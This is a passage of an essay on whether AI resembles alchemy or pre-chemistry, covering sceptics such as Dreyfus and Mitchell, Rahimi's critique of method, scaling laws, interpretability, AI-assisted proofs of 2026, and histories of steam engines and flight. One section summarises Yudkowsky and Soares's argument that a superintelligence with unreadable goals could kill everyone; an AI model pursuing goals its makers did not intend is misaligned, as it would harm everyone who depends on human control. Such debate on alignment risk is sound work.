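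The methods of 1965 were about as hopeless for language as the alchemists' recipes were for gold. But researchers got past them by replacing the methods, without first having to find a theory of intelligence. So even where Dreyfus was most clearly right, his case gives little support to premise 3 of the pre-chemistry argument, that the missing theory is what keeps a field from its goal.

### Later sceptics

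Terry Winograd, who had written a celebrated program that followed English instructions about toy blocks, compared AI with alchemy in 1977. Mitchell (2021) quotes the passage in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. Winograd wrote that AI was at the stage of pouring substances together to see what happens, without satisfactory theories. He made no forecast in the passage, although people often count him among the pessimists because of it. He also credited the alchemists' experience and curiosity with providing "the wealth of data" from which others could develop chemistry.

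Dreyfus had drawn the opposite lesson, that the alchemists should have left their retorts and looked for the true structure of the problem. Winograd's reading fits the history better, since the alchemists' work with mixtures anticipated Lavoisier's definition of an element, and nobody in the seventeenth century could have set out to study atomic nuclei instead.

Melanie Mitchell herself, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, does use the comparison in a sceptical paper. She argues that forecasts of human-level AI tend to be overconfident because they rest on four mistakes:

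- Many people assume that success at a narrow task is a step along a continuum towards general intelligence. Mitchell takes this point from Dreyfus.
- They assume that what is easy for people will be easy for machines, when walking down a crowded pavement has proved harder to automate than chess.
- Researchers use words such as "learn" and "understand" for what programs do, or name a test "reading comprehension", and then mislead themselves and others about what the programs can do.
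- They assume that intelligence is all in the brain, although research in psychology and neuroscience suggests that human thought depends on the body and the emotions.

Mitchell mentions alchemy only in her last paragraph, where she quotes Winograd and a similar remark from 2017 by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research. None of the four points depends on the comparison. Her choice of old quotations also affects who counts as an optimist. She lists Shannon as one because he expected in 1961 that something close to the robots of science fiction would emerge within 10 or 15 years. Muehlhauser counts him as a sceptic because he wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

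Mitchell gives no date for AGI, so we can't score her as we can Simon, but some of what she said about AI in 2021 is out of date. She named self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as long-promised technologies that had proved much harder than expected. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, though housekeeping robots are still rare. She thought the cycle of booms and "AI winters", when funding and interest collapse, would probably continue, but no winter has come in the five years since. She also wrote that nobody knew how to give machines common sense. Chatbots now handle many everyday situations, although nobody programmed them with the basic knowledge of space, time and other people that she thought they would need.

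The last example is less clear-cut, because common sense can mean a kind of behaviour or a kind of understanding. Mitchell has not changed her view about understanding. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she discusses why AI does not "think" or "reason" as people do. She may well be right, but a forecast of AGI in the sense used here is about the work a system can do, and Deep Blue showed that a machine can outdo people at a task without doing it the way they do.

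Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, bases his scepticism on other parts of history. He grants that AI has transformed coding and mathematics, and reports that OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. But he doubts that still greater intelligence would bring the power that people hope for or fear. The Los Alamos laboratory had some of the best physicists in the world, yet it accounted for only 4% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, while 80% went on the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. He adds that progress gets harder as a field matures, citing a study which found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

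Mukunda relies on his historical cases for much of his argument, more than Dreyfus or Mitchell ever relied on alchemy. The cases support a claim about the effects of AI, so someone could agree with his whole article and still expect AGI by 2030. The physicists at Los Alamos needed factories, but this did not make them less intelligent. Similarly, a system could meet most definitions of AGI while it waited for someone to build a laboratory or finish a clinical trial.

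The political scientist Henry Farrell compares the goals of AI enthusiasts with those of alchemists, but not their methods. In *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, a review of a book by Adam Becker, Farrell (2026) likens the hope that AGI will bring immortality and limitless wealth to the dream that led the emperor Rudolf II to waste his realm's money on the search for the philosophers' stone. The comparison may explain why people find the promise of AGI attractive, and it is a reason to check whether they believe in it because they want it to be true. It has little bearing on how hard AGI is to build, since people have long dreamt of both possible and impossible things.

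### Alchemy as a complaint about method

Ali Rahimi, then a researcher at Google, made the best-known recent comparison in December 2017, when he accepted a prize at NIPS, the leading machine learning conference, for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. He said in his speech that machine learning had become alchemy. He said that alchemy had worked, and credited it with advances in metallurgy, dyeing and glass-making, but that alchemists had also believed they could turn base metals into gold.

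Rahimi gave examples of methods that engineers relied on but could not explain. One engineer had told him about a system whose error rate jumped from under 25% to nearly 100% after someone on another team changed how the underlying software rounded numbers. Rahimi also described a network small and simple enough to analyse fully, on which the standard training method stalled while an older method quickly found the exact solution. He suggested that if researchers did not understand failures in such a simple case, they could hardly expect to diagnose them in a large network.

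His main example was batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals passing between the layers of a network so that their average and spread stay steady during training. It makes training much faster, and by 2017 engineers used it almost everywhere. In 2015 its inventors, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, had said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", the drift in each layer's inputs as the layers before it change. Rahimi objected that nobody had shown this was why it helped.

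A test the next year supported him. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT added noise after the rescaling step to bring the drift back, and the networks still trained about as well as with ordinary batch normalisation. For three years, engineers had used a technique that worked while accepting an explanation that was probably wrong, much as bleachers used chlorine while chemists thought it was a compound of oxygen.

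Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied within days that the charge of alchemy was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He wrote that engineering usually comes before theory, citing the telescope and the steam engine. He added that too much respect for theory had already done harm. Researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training them would reliably reach a good solution, even though the networks worked well in practice.

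This last point bears directly on premise 3. If LeCun is right, the field lost a decade because researchers insisted on a theory, not because they lacked one. Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than their tone suggests. Rahimi accepted that the methods worked, and LeCun accepted that understanding them was a worthwhile goal. They differed over whether researchers were neglecting the simple experiments and theorems that would provide this understanding. Their dispute doesn't imply a date for AGI. The comparison with alchemy didn't strengthen Rahimi's examples, though it probably brought them to far more people.

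### Alchemy as a warning

Rahimi said he would not have minded alchemy in photo-sharing software, but that people were starting to use machine learning in health care and in systems that shape public debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take a similar worry much further. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), "An Alchemy, Not a Science" is the title of the chapter on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

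Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how companies make modern AI. Engineers set up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than designing it part by part, and nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers. Proposals for making a superintelligence safe, such as training it to care about truth, seem to them more like an alchemist's hopes than an engineer's plans, because nobody knows in enough detail what would go wrong or why. Alchemists could usually try again after a failed experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares believe the first serious failure with a superintelligence would kill everyone.

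This argument depends on premise 2 of the pre-chemistry argument, that AI lacks a basic theory, but fits poorly with premise 3. Yudkowsky and Soares think that companies can keep making AI more capable by trial and error, and that only making it safe requires deep understanding. In terms of eighteenth-century chemistry, building a superintelligence would be like making sulphuric acid, which manufacturers managed sixty years before anyone could explain the process, and aligning it would be like making gold. They do not commit to a date, but they want governments to stop the work now, which would make little sense if the lack of a theory were going to hold AI back for a century.

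The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2026) also thinks the missing theory may matter more for safety than for progress. In *Without a theory of intelligence*, he says that nobody knows what intelligence is, how to measure it, or what the smallest thing that could produce it would be. He compares AI with steam engines before there was a theory of heat, when engineers lost decades to inefficient designs but still had working engines. He expects AI to keep advancing with or without a theory, but thinks there is a good chance that real alignment will require one.

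The comparison with alchemy illustrates Yudkowsky and Soares's case but does not prove it. Whether trial and error can make AI safe depends on how training shapes a system's goals and how many failures people would survive, and the history of alchemy provides no evidence about either. Yet anyone who accepts their premises has reason to hope that the pre-chemistry argument is right about timelines. If AI could not advance much further without a theory of intelligence, researchers would have that theory before they could build anything so dangerous that they would need the theory to make it safe.

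## Whether AI today resembles a science without its basic theory

Kelly, Yudkowsky and Soares all accept premise 2 of the pre-chemistry argument, that AI lacks a basic theory, and LeCun replied to Rahimi only that theory tends to come after engineering. But a field can lack a full theory and still be much better off than chemistry was in 1750. Chemists then had four particular troubles:

- They had no agreed elements and few agreed units. Cavendish still counted water as an element in 1784.
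- They repaired their theory after each failure, as when believers in phlogiston explained away the weight that metals gain on heating.
- Their results often did not transfer. A recipe that worked with one supplier's materials could fail with another's, because nobody knew which impurities mattered.
- Their theory made no quantitative predictions. Priestley foresaw that lead calx would absorb inflammable air, but phlogiston theory gave him no figure for how much.

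### What engineers can predict

AI differs most from early chemistry in its quantitative predictions. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large amount of text. Engineers measure its errors by the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5%.

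A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as models and their training data grow. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and fitted this one:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

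DeepMind already had a much larger model, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993. Most of the avoidable loss comes from the last term, so Gopher had been trained on too little text for its size. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens takes only slightly more computing to train, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937. DeepMind trained this smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on almost every test. On a large multiple-choice exam, Chinchilla scored 67.5% and Gopher 60%.

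The constants were less exact than they looked. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data they recovered from the original paper's graphs. Their version gives 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, which preserves the order but more than halves the gap.

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, using results from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. Phlogiston chemists could not have made a comparable forecast in their own field.

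Kelly therefore goes too far when he argues that people without a theory of intelligence can never predict what AI will do. He wants a theory that engineers could use before a $100 million training run to work out whether their approach is close to the best possible. Scaling laws already do part of this, since they show how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more data. But they don't show whether today's LLMs achieve 1% or 90% of what is physically possible on the same chips, which Kelly also wants to know.

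It is also hard to predict particular abilities from the loss. A fall from 1.99 to 1.94 doesn't show which exam questions a model will now get right. OpenAI managed to forecast GPT-4's success rate on some programming problems, but reported that other abilities were hard to predict. On one reasoning task, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

There is also no accepted explanation of why scaling laws hold. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that a network divides the space of possible inputs more finely as it grows, so the rate of improvement depends on how many dimensions the data really have. Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggested instead that networks learn many separate skills, starting with the most useful, and that each further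 skill is needed less often. Both ideas can produce a smooth curve of the right shape, so researchers cannot choose between them from the curve alone, much as chemists could not choose between Cavendish and Lavoisier by weighing alone.

Scaling laws are perhaps closest to Boyle's law of 1662, under which halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure. People used the law successfully for nearly two centuries before physicists agreed on why it was true.

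### Units and elements

Engineers use standard units to measure what goes into a model: operations for computing, parameters for size and tokens for data. They have no unit for the intelligence that comes out, and Kelly points out that nobody knows whether intelligence is one thing or several. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, organise the field's history around the question of what kind of thing intelligence is, which researchers have answered differently over time. They doubt that trends in benchmark scores can settle whether the recent acceleration is a change in kind or only the result of larger budgets.

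Melanie Mitchell makes a more practical complaint in her interview with Quanta Magazine, where she argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and should borrow from psychologists who study babies and animals. She cites Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. A psychologist tested him with questioners who did not know the answers and found that he had been reading questioners' body language. A right answer from an AI system may likewise come from something other than the ability a test was meant to measure. A wrong answer can also have an irrelevant cause, so her warning applies to both optimists' and sceptics' evidence.

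Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, are looking for something like chemical elements. They can now trace some of a model's steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal activity that stood for Texas between the activity for "Dallas" and the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with the corresponding activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This was the effect they had predicted, which is good evidence that they understood that step. But their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

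In 2026 researchers still disagreed about what the elements of a neural network are. The usual view is that a single neuron, the smallest working unit of a network, mixes several unrelated concepts, so researchers must extract the real elements by further analysis. Nick Cammarata (2026) of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activity count separately. Another study, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

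If they are right, the field had overlooked an obvious and natural set of elements. Such disputes are to be expected in a young science, but experiments can settle this one. Lavoisier's list of elements included lime and caloric, and later chemists corrected it without abandoning his approach. A complete catalogue of neurons would still not explain why training produces them or show what the next model will be able to do.

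### Repairs and transfer

AI companies constantly repair their systems. When a chatbot fails at one kind of question, engineers often add examples of that kind to the next round of training. Kelly describes present efforts to give AI good values as "unscientific trial and error". A sceptic could also see the larger steps of recent years, such as bigger models, human ratings and written reasoning, as patches on a method that kept falling short.

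Written reasoning resembles Roebuck's lead chambers more than Chardenon's buoyant phlogiston, because it let models solve problems they could not solve before. Chardenon's idea reconciled a theory with an awkward fact but gave chemists no new ability. AI researchers have also given up quantitative claims that failed. A scaling law that OpenAI published in 2020 recommended making a model 5.5 times larger and its data only 1.8 times larger for every tenfold increase in computing. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that the two should grow in equal proportion, and other developers largely followed them. The accepted explanation of batch normalisation, which lasted three years on little evidence, is a better example for the sceptic.

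Some working methods still look like recipes. The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which an LLM writes and improves programs, on 67 mathematical problems. He says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that it seemed to do better when they encouraged it with phrases such as "You can do this", and that they don't know why. AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution for 23 of the problems, equalled it for 36, and fell short on the other eight.

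AI methods transfer well between fields. Engineers use the transformer, invented for translation, on images, sound and proteins. But a model's success on one task is a poor guide to its success on another that looks no harder to a person. Because a trained network is a file, anyone with a copy can repeat an experiment on it, which chemists with impure materials could not do. Companies keep their best models to themselves, as alchemists kept their recipes, but outsiders can often check what those models produce.

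| Mark of early chemistry | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreed units | Lacks this mark for computing, data and loss; has it for intelligence |
| No agreed elements | Disputed: researchers disagree about whether neurons are the natural elements |
| Repairs after each failure | Disputed: common in products, less common in quantitative claims |
| Results that do not transfer | Lacks this mark for methods; has it for many abilities |
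| No quantitative prediction | Lacks this mark for loss; has it for many abilities |

Premise 2 is therefore true if it means that nobody can explain what intelligence is or why scaling produces it, but false if it means that AI engineers have only recipes, as the chemists of 1750 did.

### The test of new concepts

Without a theory of intelligence, nobody can derive what today's systems lack. Sceptics have instead looked for an ability that a system could not get by imitating people, and they have emphasised creating new concepts most. In the comments on his 2023 post about AGI timelines, Benson-Tilsen and several readers discussed whether an AI doing this would change his mind.

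He was reluctant to name a specific test. Companies train their models on short tasks with clear answers, he argued, so a model might pass almost any well-defined test without having the understanding it was meant to measure. He cared about whether a system understands an idea deeply enough to find new instances of it, revise it after learning something new, and work out its consequences.

One reader suggested that an LLM might solve a mathematical problem by introducing a definition people found compelling and useful. Benson-Tilsen replied that this would not impress him much, because a simple script could combine properties of topological spaces into new definitions, and a few of those might be useful. But he would have thought it "pretty crazy" if an LLM had invented a standard definition of curvature before any mathematician did. He later accepted that AI might soon form a few partial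 concepts. He would think AGI was substantially closer if a model working in a field that needed new concepts produced them about as often as a human scientist, and they were about as good.

Other readers questioned whether the test matters. One thought that creativity is mostly combining existing concepts, and that very clever people just have better concepts to combine and search among them more efficiently. Another argued that powerful new concepts are rare and spread slowly, so a system that used existing ones with great skill could far exceed human ability without inventing any. If the second reader is right, a system could fail the test and still be AGI by most definitions.

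The mathematics of 2026 is the best evidence so far, and the first major results looked to many people like combinations of existing ideas. In May a model from OpenAI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model applied algebraic number theory to a question in elementary geometry. Physics World repeats a remark from OpenAI's own announcement, in which the number theorist Arul Shankar says such models can have "original ingenious ideas". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers as saying that the model "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". He still did not think any human deserved credit for the solution.

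In September Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with substantial help from AI, showed that solutions to several equations of fluid flow can become infinite in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) called the result a remarkable achievement that extended an approach two other mathematicians had developed.

The most instructive case came on October 6, when OpenAI released more than 370 results. One concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It says that certain zeros of a function, which control how the primes are spread out, all lie on a single line. OpenAI proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeros lie within a fixed distance of that line, short of the edges of the strip already known to contain them. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to require new concepts. According to Quanta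 Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof required none, and the number theorist Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

Other results seem to contain something new. In August Claude, Anthropic's model, made progress on a problem about the distribution of the primes. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. The October release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for most of her career, read the proof the same day, and her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), published her reactions in *Shtetl-Optimized*. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new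 bizarre code", and suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist.

That code may be the closest yet to what the reader proposed, a new definition that solves a problem. The reader also required the definition to be compelling and useful, which depends on whether mathematicians use it elsewhere.

In November AI settled several more famous questions:

- The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are zeros and ones and whose output lies between 0 and 1. It says that if the output varies enough, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on it. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that this rules out a class of quantum speed-ups that most experts did not believe in anyway.
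- The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron, where "short" means no longer than some polynomial in its dimension and number of faces. Gil Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026) reports OpenAI's disproof. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls it one of the two big open problems in optimisation, and OpenAI solved the other at the same time.
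- The matrix multiplication exponent ω measures how fast the work of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices must grow, roughly as *n* to the power ω. OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Many experts had confidently expected 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had never expected a proof that ω exceeds 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous problem in computer science.

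Aaronson's surprise suggests that the last proof contains some new method, though an unexpected combination of known methods could have surprised him as much. In all three cases people had posed the question and defined its terms. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown made a similar point in the summer, before these results, saying that the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics".

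The full Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case to judge. On November 20 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. Several independent checkers had accepted it, and two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement.

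Few people can yet say what ideas the proof contains. Kevin Buzzard, an expert on Lean, says in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao thought on a first look that it used the full power of the Langlands programme, a network of deep links between number theory and other branches of mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects other early reactions. Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, while Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano discussed what its new ideas could lead to. According to a summary of Alpöge's own account in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he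 steered the search towards a setting in which two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share and understand. That standard is too strict for deciding whether the theorem is true, which the checkers have settled, but it suits the test of new concepts. Other mathematicians can't yet use a concept that nobody can extract from 17 million lines, though they may still extract it. Experts unpacked the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks of its release, although that proof was far shorter.

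On this evidence, AI has probably passed the weaker test of producing a new definition that helps solve a problem. Nobody has shown that it produces good concepts as often as a human scientist, which was Benson-Tilsen's actual standard. He also said in advance that he might misjudge how much of a problem requires conceptual progress and how much is what he called "algebraic" work, so a sceptic can consistently accept all these proofs.

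The quasi-Riemann proof should nevertheless make sceptics less confident. Experts in the subject believed they needed a new concept to find the answer, and they were wrong. People who think AGI needs undiscovered concepts could be making the same mistake, and they know much less about their problem than those experts knew about theirs.

### Where nobody can check the answer

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field for AI. A company can have a model attempt a huge number of problems and reward it for right answers, provided the answers can be checked. Lean can check formal proofs, but no program can reliably identify which research questions are worth asking.

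In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still call the technology transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured one open-ended skill, judgement about research. They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. That is about 55 pairs, and tossing a coin would do at least as well roughly one time in 25. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, which did no better. They scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, scored below it.

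The study is small, and it grades models against experts' opinions, which could be wrong, so a model with better taste than the experts would lose marks. But nobody has shown that the models' choices lead to better research, and the same company's models were settling famous conjectures in the same month.

The gap also exists in the mathematics itself. Lean checks a proof but not the explanation that comes with it, and the explanations have been poor. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without help from AI, and its citations often irrelevant. According to Torres, written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's short outline "reads like it was written by an insane person". Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, whose work Torres also describes, showed that the Lean proof OpenAI released with its Navier–Stokes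 result does not match the written one.

Human judgement still played a part in the hardest problem. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge guided Claude through months of work on the Riemann hypothesis. One expert working with a model did what generations of mathematicians had failed to do, though the expert still had to choose the direction.

If AGI depends on a theory of intelligence, the search for that theory will be open-ended, at least at first. Kelly hopes that AI will help researchers find it, as the microscope helped biologists develop germ theory, because they can open, probe and alter an artificial mind in ways that are impossible with a brain. Models can already run and analyse many such experiments, but TASTE suggests that people will still have to decide which ones are worth running.

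## Whether a thing can be built before it is understood

Premise 3 of the pre-chemistry argument is that a field fails to reach its goal because it lacks a theory. This is not always true. Manufacturers made sulphuric acid without the relevant theory, and mine owners used steam engines to pump water for more than a century before there was a theory of heat engines. A sceptic can still claim that a field without a theory usually makes no progress. How plausible that is depends on whether the field already has a method that works.

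### No theory and no method

People can improve a method they don't understand if it already works a little, because they can vary it and keep the changes that work better. In 1712 the English ironmonger Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine that filled a cylinder with steam and cooled it with a jet of water, so that atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The engine wasted nearly all of its heat, but it pumped water, and anyone could measure how much water it raised per bushel of coal. Around 1770 the engineer John Smeaton built a small test engine, altered one feature at a time, and nearly doubled the work that such engines did with the same coal, without a theory of heat engines to guide him.

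Alchemists who tried to make gold had no working process to improve. No honest recipe produced any gold, so they could not compare recipes by yield and relied on other signs, such as a change of colour. Dreyfus mocked this in his 1965 paper by imagining an alchemist who has made many beautifully coloured solutions and thinks it petty of a critic to ask about gold.

Newcomen and the alchemists could both point to steady improvement in something, though neither could explain their results. But even a weak engine does some of the work of a strong one, while the alchemists' yellow liquid contained no gold. Premise 3 is plausible for people in the alchemists' position and mostly wrong for people in Newcomen's.

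Theory is still valuable to people who have a working method. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the most work an engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures between which it runs. In modern terms, the highest possible efficiency is

1 − T_cold/T_hot,

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine with steam at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 K) can turn at most 1 − 303/373, or about 19%, of its heat into work. Newcomen's engines managed 1% at best, so the formula would have shown their builders how much room they had. AI engineers have no such figure. Carnot, incidentally, reached his result while believing in caloric, Lavoisier's fluid of heat.

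### Which came first

The table gives dates for ten achievements and for a theory that explains each one.

| Achievement | Date | Theory | Date | The theory came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective breeding | About 10,000 years ago | Mendel's laws of inheritance | 1866 | About 10,000 years later |
| Newcomen's steam engine | 1712 | Carnot's theory of heat engines | 1824 | 112 years later |
| Sulphuric acid from lead chambers | 1746 | Clément and Desormes on nitrogen oxides | 1806 | 60 years later |
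| Jenner's smallpox vaccination | 1796 | Behring and Kitasato on immunity carried in the blood | 1890 | 94 years later |
| Aspirin on sale | 1899 | Vane on how aspirin acts in the body | 1971 | 72 years later |
| Powered flight | 1903 | Circulation theory of lift | 1902–1907 | At about the same time |
| Hertz's radio waves | 1887 | Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism | 1865 | 22 years earlier |
| Gold from mercury | 1940 | Rutherford on the transmutation of nuclei | 1919 | 21 years earlier |
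| Fission bomb | 1945 | Meitner and Frisch on fission | 1939 | 6 years earlier |
| Laser | 1960 | Einstein on stimulated emission of light | 1917 | 43 years earlier |

Most of these dates are debatable. For example, Newcomen's engine relied on atmospheric pressure, which Evangelista Torricelli had demonstrated in the 1640s, so it had some theory behind it. The examples were also chosen to include both orders, so the number of rows of each kind doesn't show how common each is.

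One difference between the cases that matters for AI is that, where the theory came later, people could usually find a weak version of the thing by accident. Farmers noticed that milkmaids who had caught cowpox did not get smallpox, and shepherds could breed from whichever sheep happened to have the best wool.

A fission bomb has no weak version that people could improve gradually by keeping whichever design explodes best. Each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split *k* others on average, so after *n* rounds one fission has led to *k*ⁿ. If *k* is 0.9, the reaction has almost died out after 80 rounds (0.9⁸⁰ is about 0.0002). If *k* is 2, one fission has led to about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. A laser likewise needs more atoms in a high-energy state than in a lower one, which heating alone never produces.

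Radio fits this pattern less well. David Hughes picked up signals from a spark transmitter in 1879, eight years before Heinrich Hertz, but leading scientists persuaded him that he had found only a familiar electrical effect. He did not have Maxwell's theory in mind, so he abandoned a method that worked.

If general intelligence comes in degrees, engineers can work toward it through gradual improvements, as Smeaton did with the steam engine. They may need to understand what they are trying to build first if it has a threshold, as a nuclear bomb does.

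### How the Wrights achieved flight

The airplane was built with only a partial understanding of flight. Wilbur and Orville Wright, who had a bicycle business in Dayton, Ohio, took up the subject after the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal died in an experiment in 1896. They read the main books on flight, and in *The Early History of the Airplane* they credited these books with giving them a good general understanding of the problem and saving them from hopeless directions. They learned mainly about other people's designs and measurements, since none of the books contained a reliable theory of why a wing lifts.

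The Wrights' first important idea was to build a machine that would not right itself and to let the pilot balance it by twisting the wings so that the left and right sides met the air at different angles. Most earlier designers had wanted a machine that would right itself, and often set the wings in a shallow V for this purpose. That worked in calm air, but in a wind the same forces upset the machine. Lilienthal had balanced by shifting his body, but the Wrights saw that this would fail on larger machines, because the disturbing forces grow with the area of the wings while the pilot's weight stays the same.

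They had more trouble with lift. Designers of the time calculated it as

L = k × V² × S × C,

where L is the lift in pounds, V the speed of the air in miles per hour, S the wing area in square feet, and C a number for the shape and angle of the wing. The constant k is the push of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a square foot that faces it. The usual value, 0.005, came from the same John Smeaton who improved Newcomen's engine. According to *Kitty Hawk in a Box*, he had worked it out for windmills, and people had used it for nearly a century and a half.

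NASA reports that the Wrights' 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had calculated. From their flights, they concluded that the coefficient k in the lift equation was nearer 0.0033, close to the modern value, which NASA gives as 0.00326. But this correction lowers the predicted lift only to 66% of the original figure, and the glider produced about half the corrected figure.

They therefore suspected Lilienthal's values for C. To check them, they attached a small wing and a flat plate to a bicycle wheel, mounted the wheel on the handlebars of a bicycle, and rode it through Dayton to make a wind. The lift again came out too low, but the test was crude. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, a square box with a fan at one end, and made balances for it from hacksaw blades and wire. They cut between one and two hundred miniature wings from sheet steel and tested them quickly, then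 measured the best ones carefully, changing one feature at a time. NASA says they measured about 30 in this second stage, while the brothers said nearly 50. The brothers also said they measured each wing at every 2½ degrees from 0 to 45, which would make some 900 readings.

Lilienthal's table turned out to be largely right, but it described one shape of wing, and the Wrights had applied it to a much stubbier one. They remembered the episode more harshly, writing that "truth and error were everywhere so intimately mixed" that after two years they "cast it all aside" and relied on their own figures.

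The Wright brothers measured more pressure on a square plate tilted at 30 degrees to the wind than on one at 45, which looked like a mistake because it contradicted all earlier measurements. To check, they built a weathervane with two plates set 80 degrees apart. If their figures were right, the vane could not point steadily into the wind. As soon as it turned slightly, the wind would push harder on the plate at the smaller angle and turn the vane further, until the plates stood at about 30 and 50 degrees. The vane did this, confirming a prediction the brothers had made from measurements they could not explain.

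The Wright brothers did need a theory for their propellers. They had expected to borrow one from marine engineers, but found only rules of thumb, although ships had used screw propellers for much of the nineteenth century. William Rankine and William Froude had published partial theories in 1865 and 1878, which the brothers evidently missed. They could not run a long series of trials, so they treated a propeller as a wing that travels in a spiral and tried to work out the forces on it. After months of argument, they could calculate a design. Their first propellers turned 66% of the power they received into useful work, about a third more than those of their rivals Hiram Maxim and Samuel Langley.

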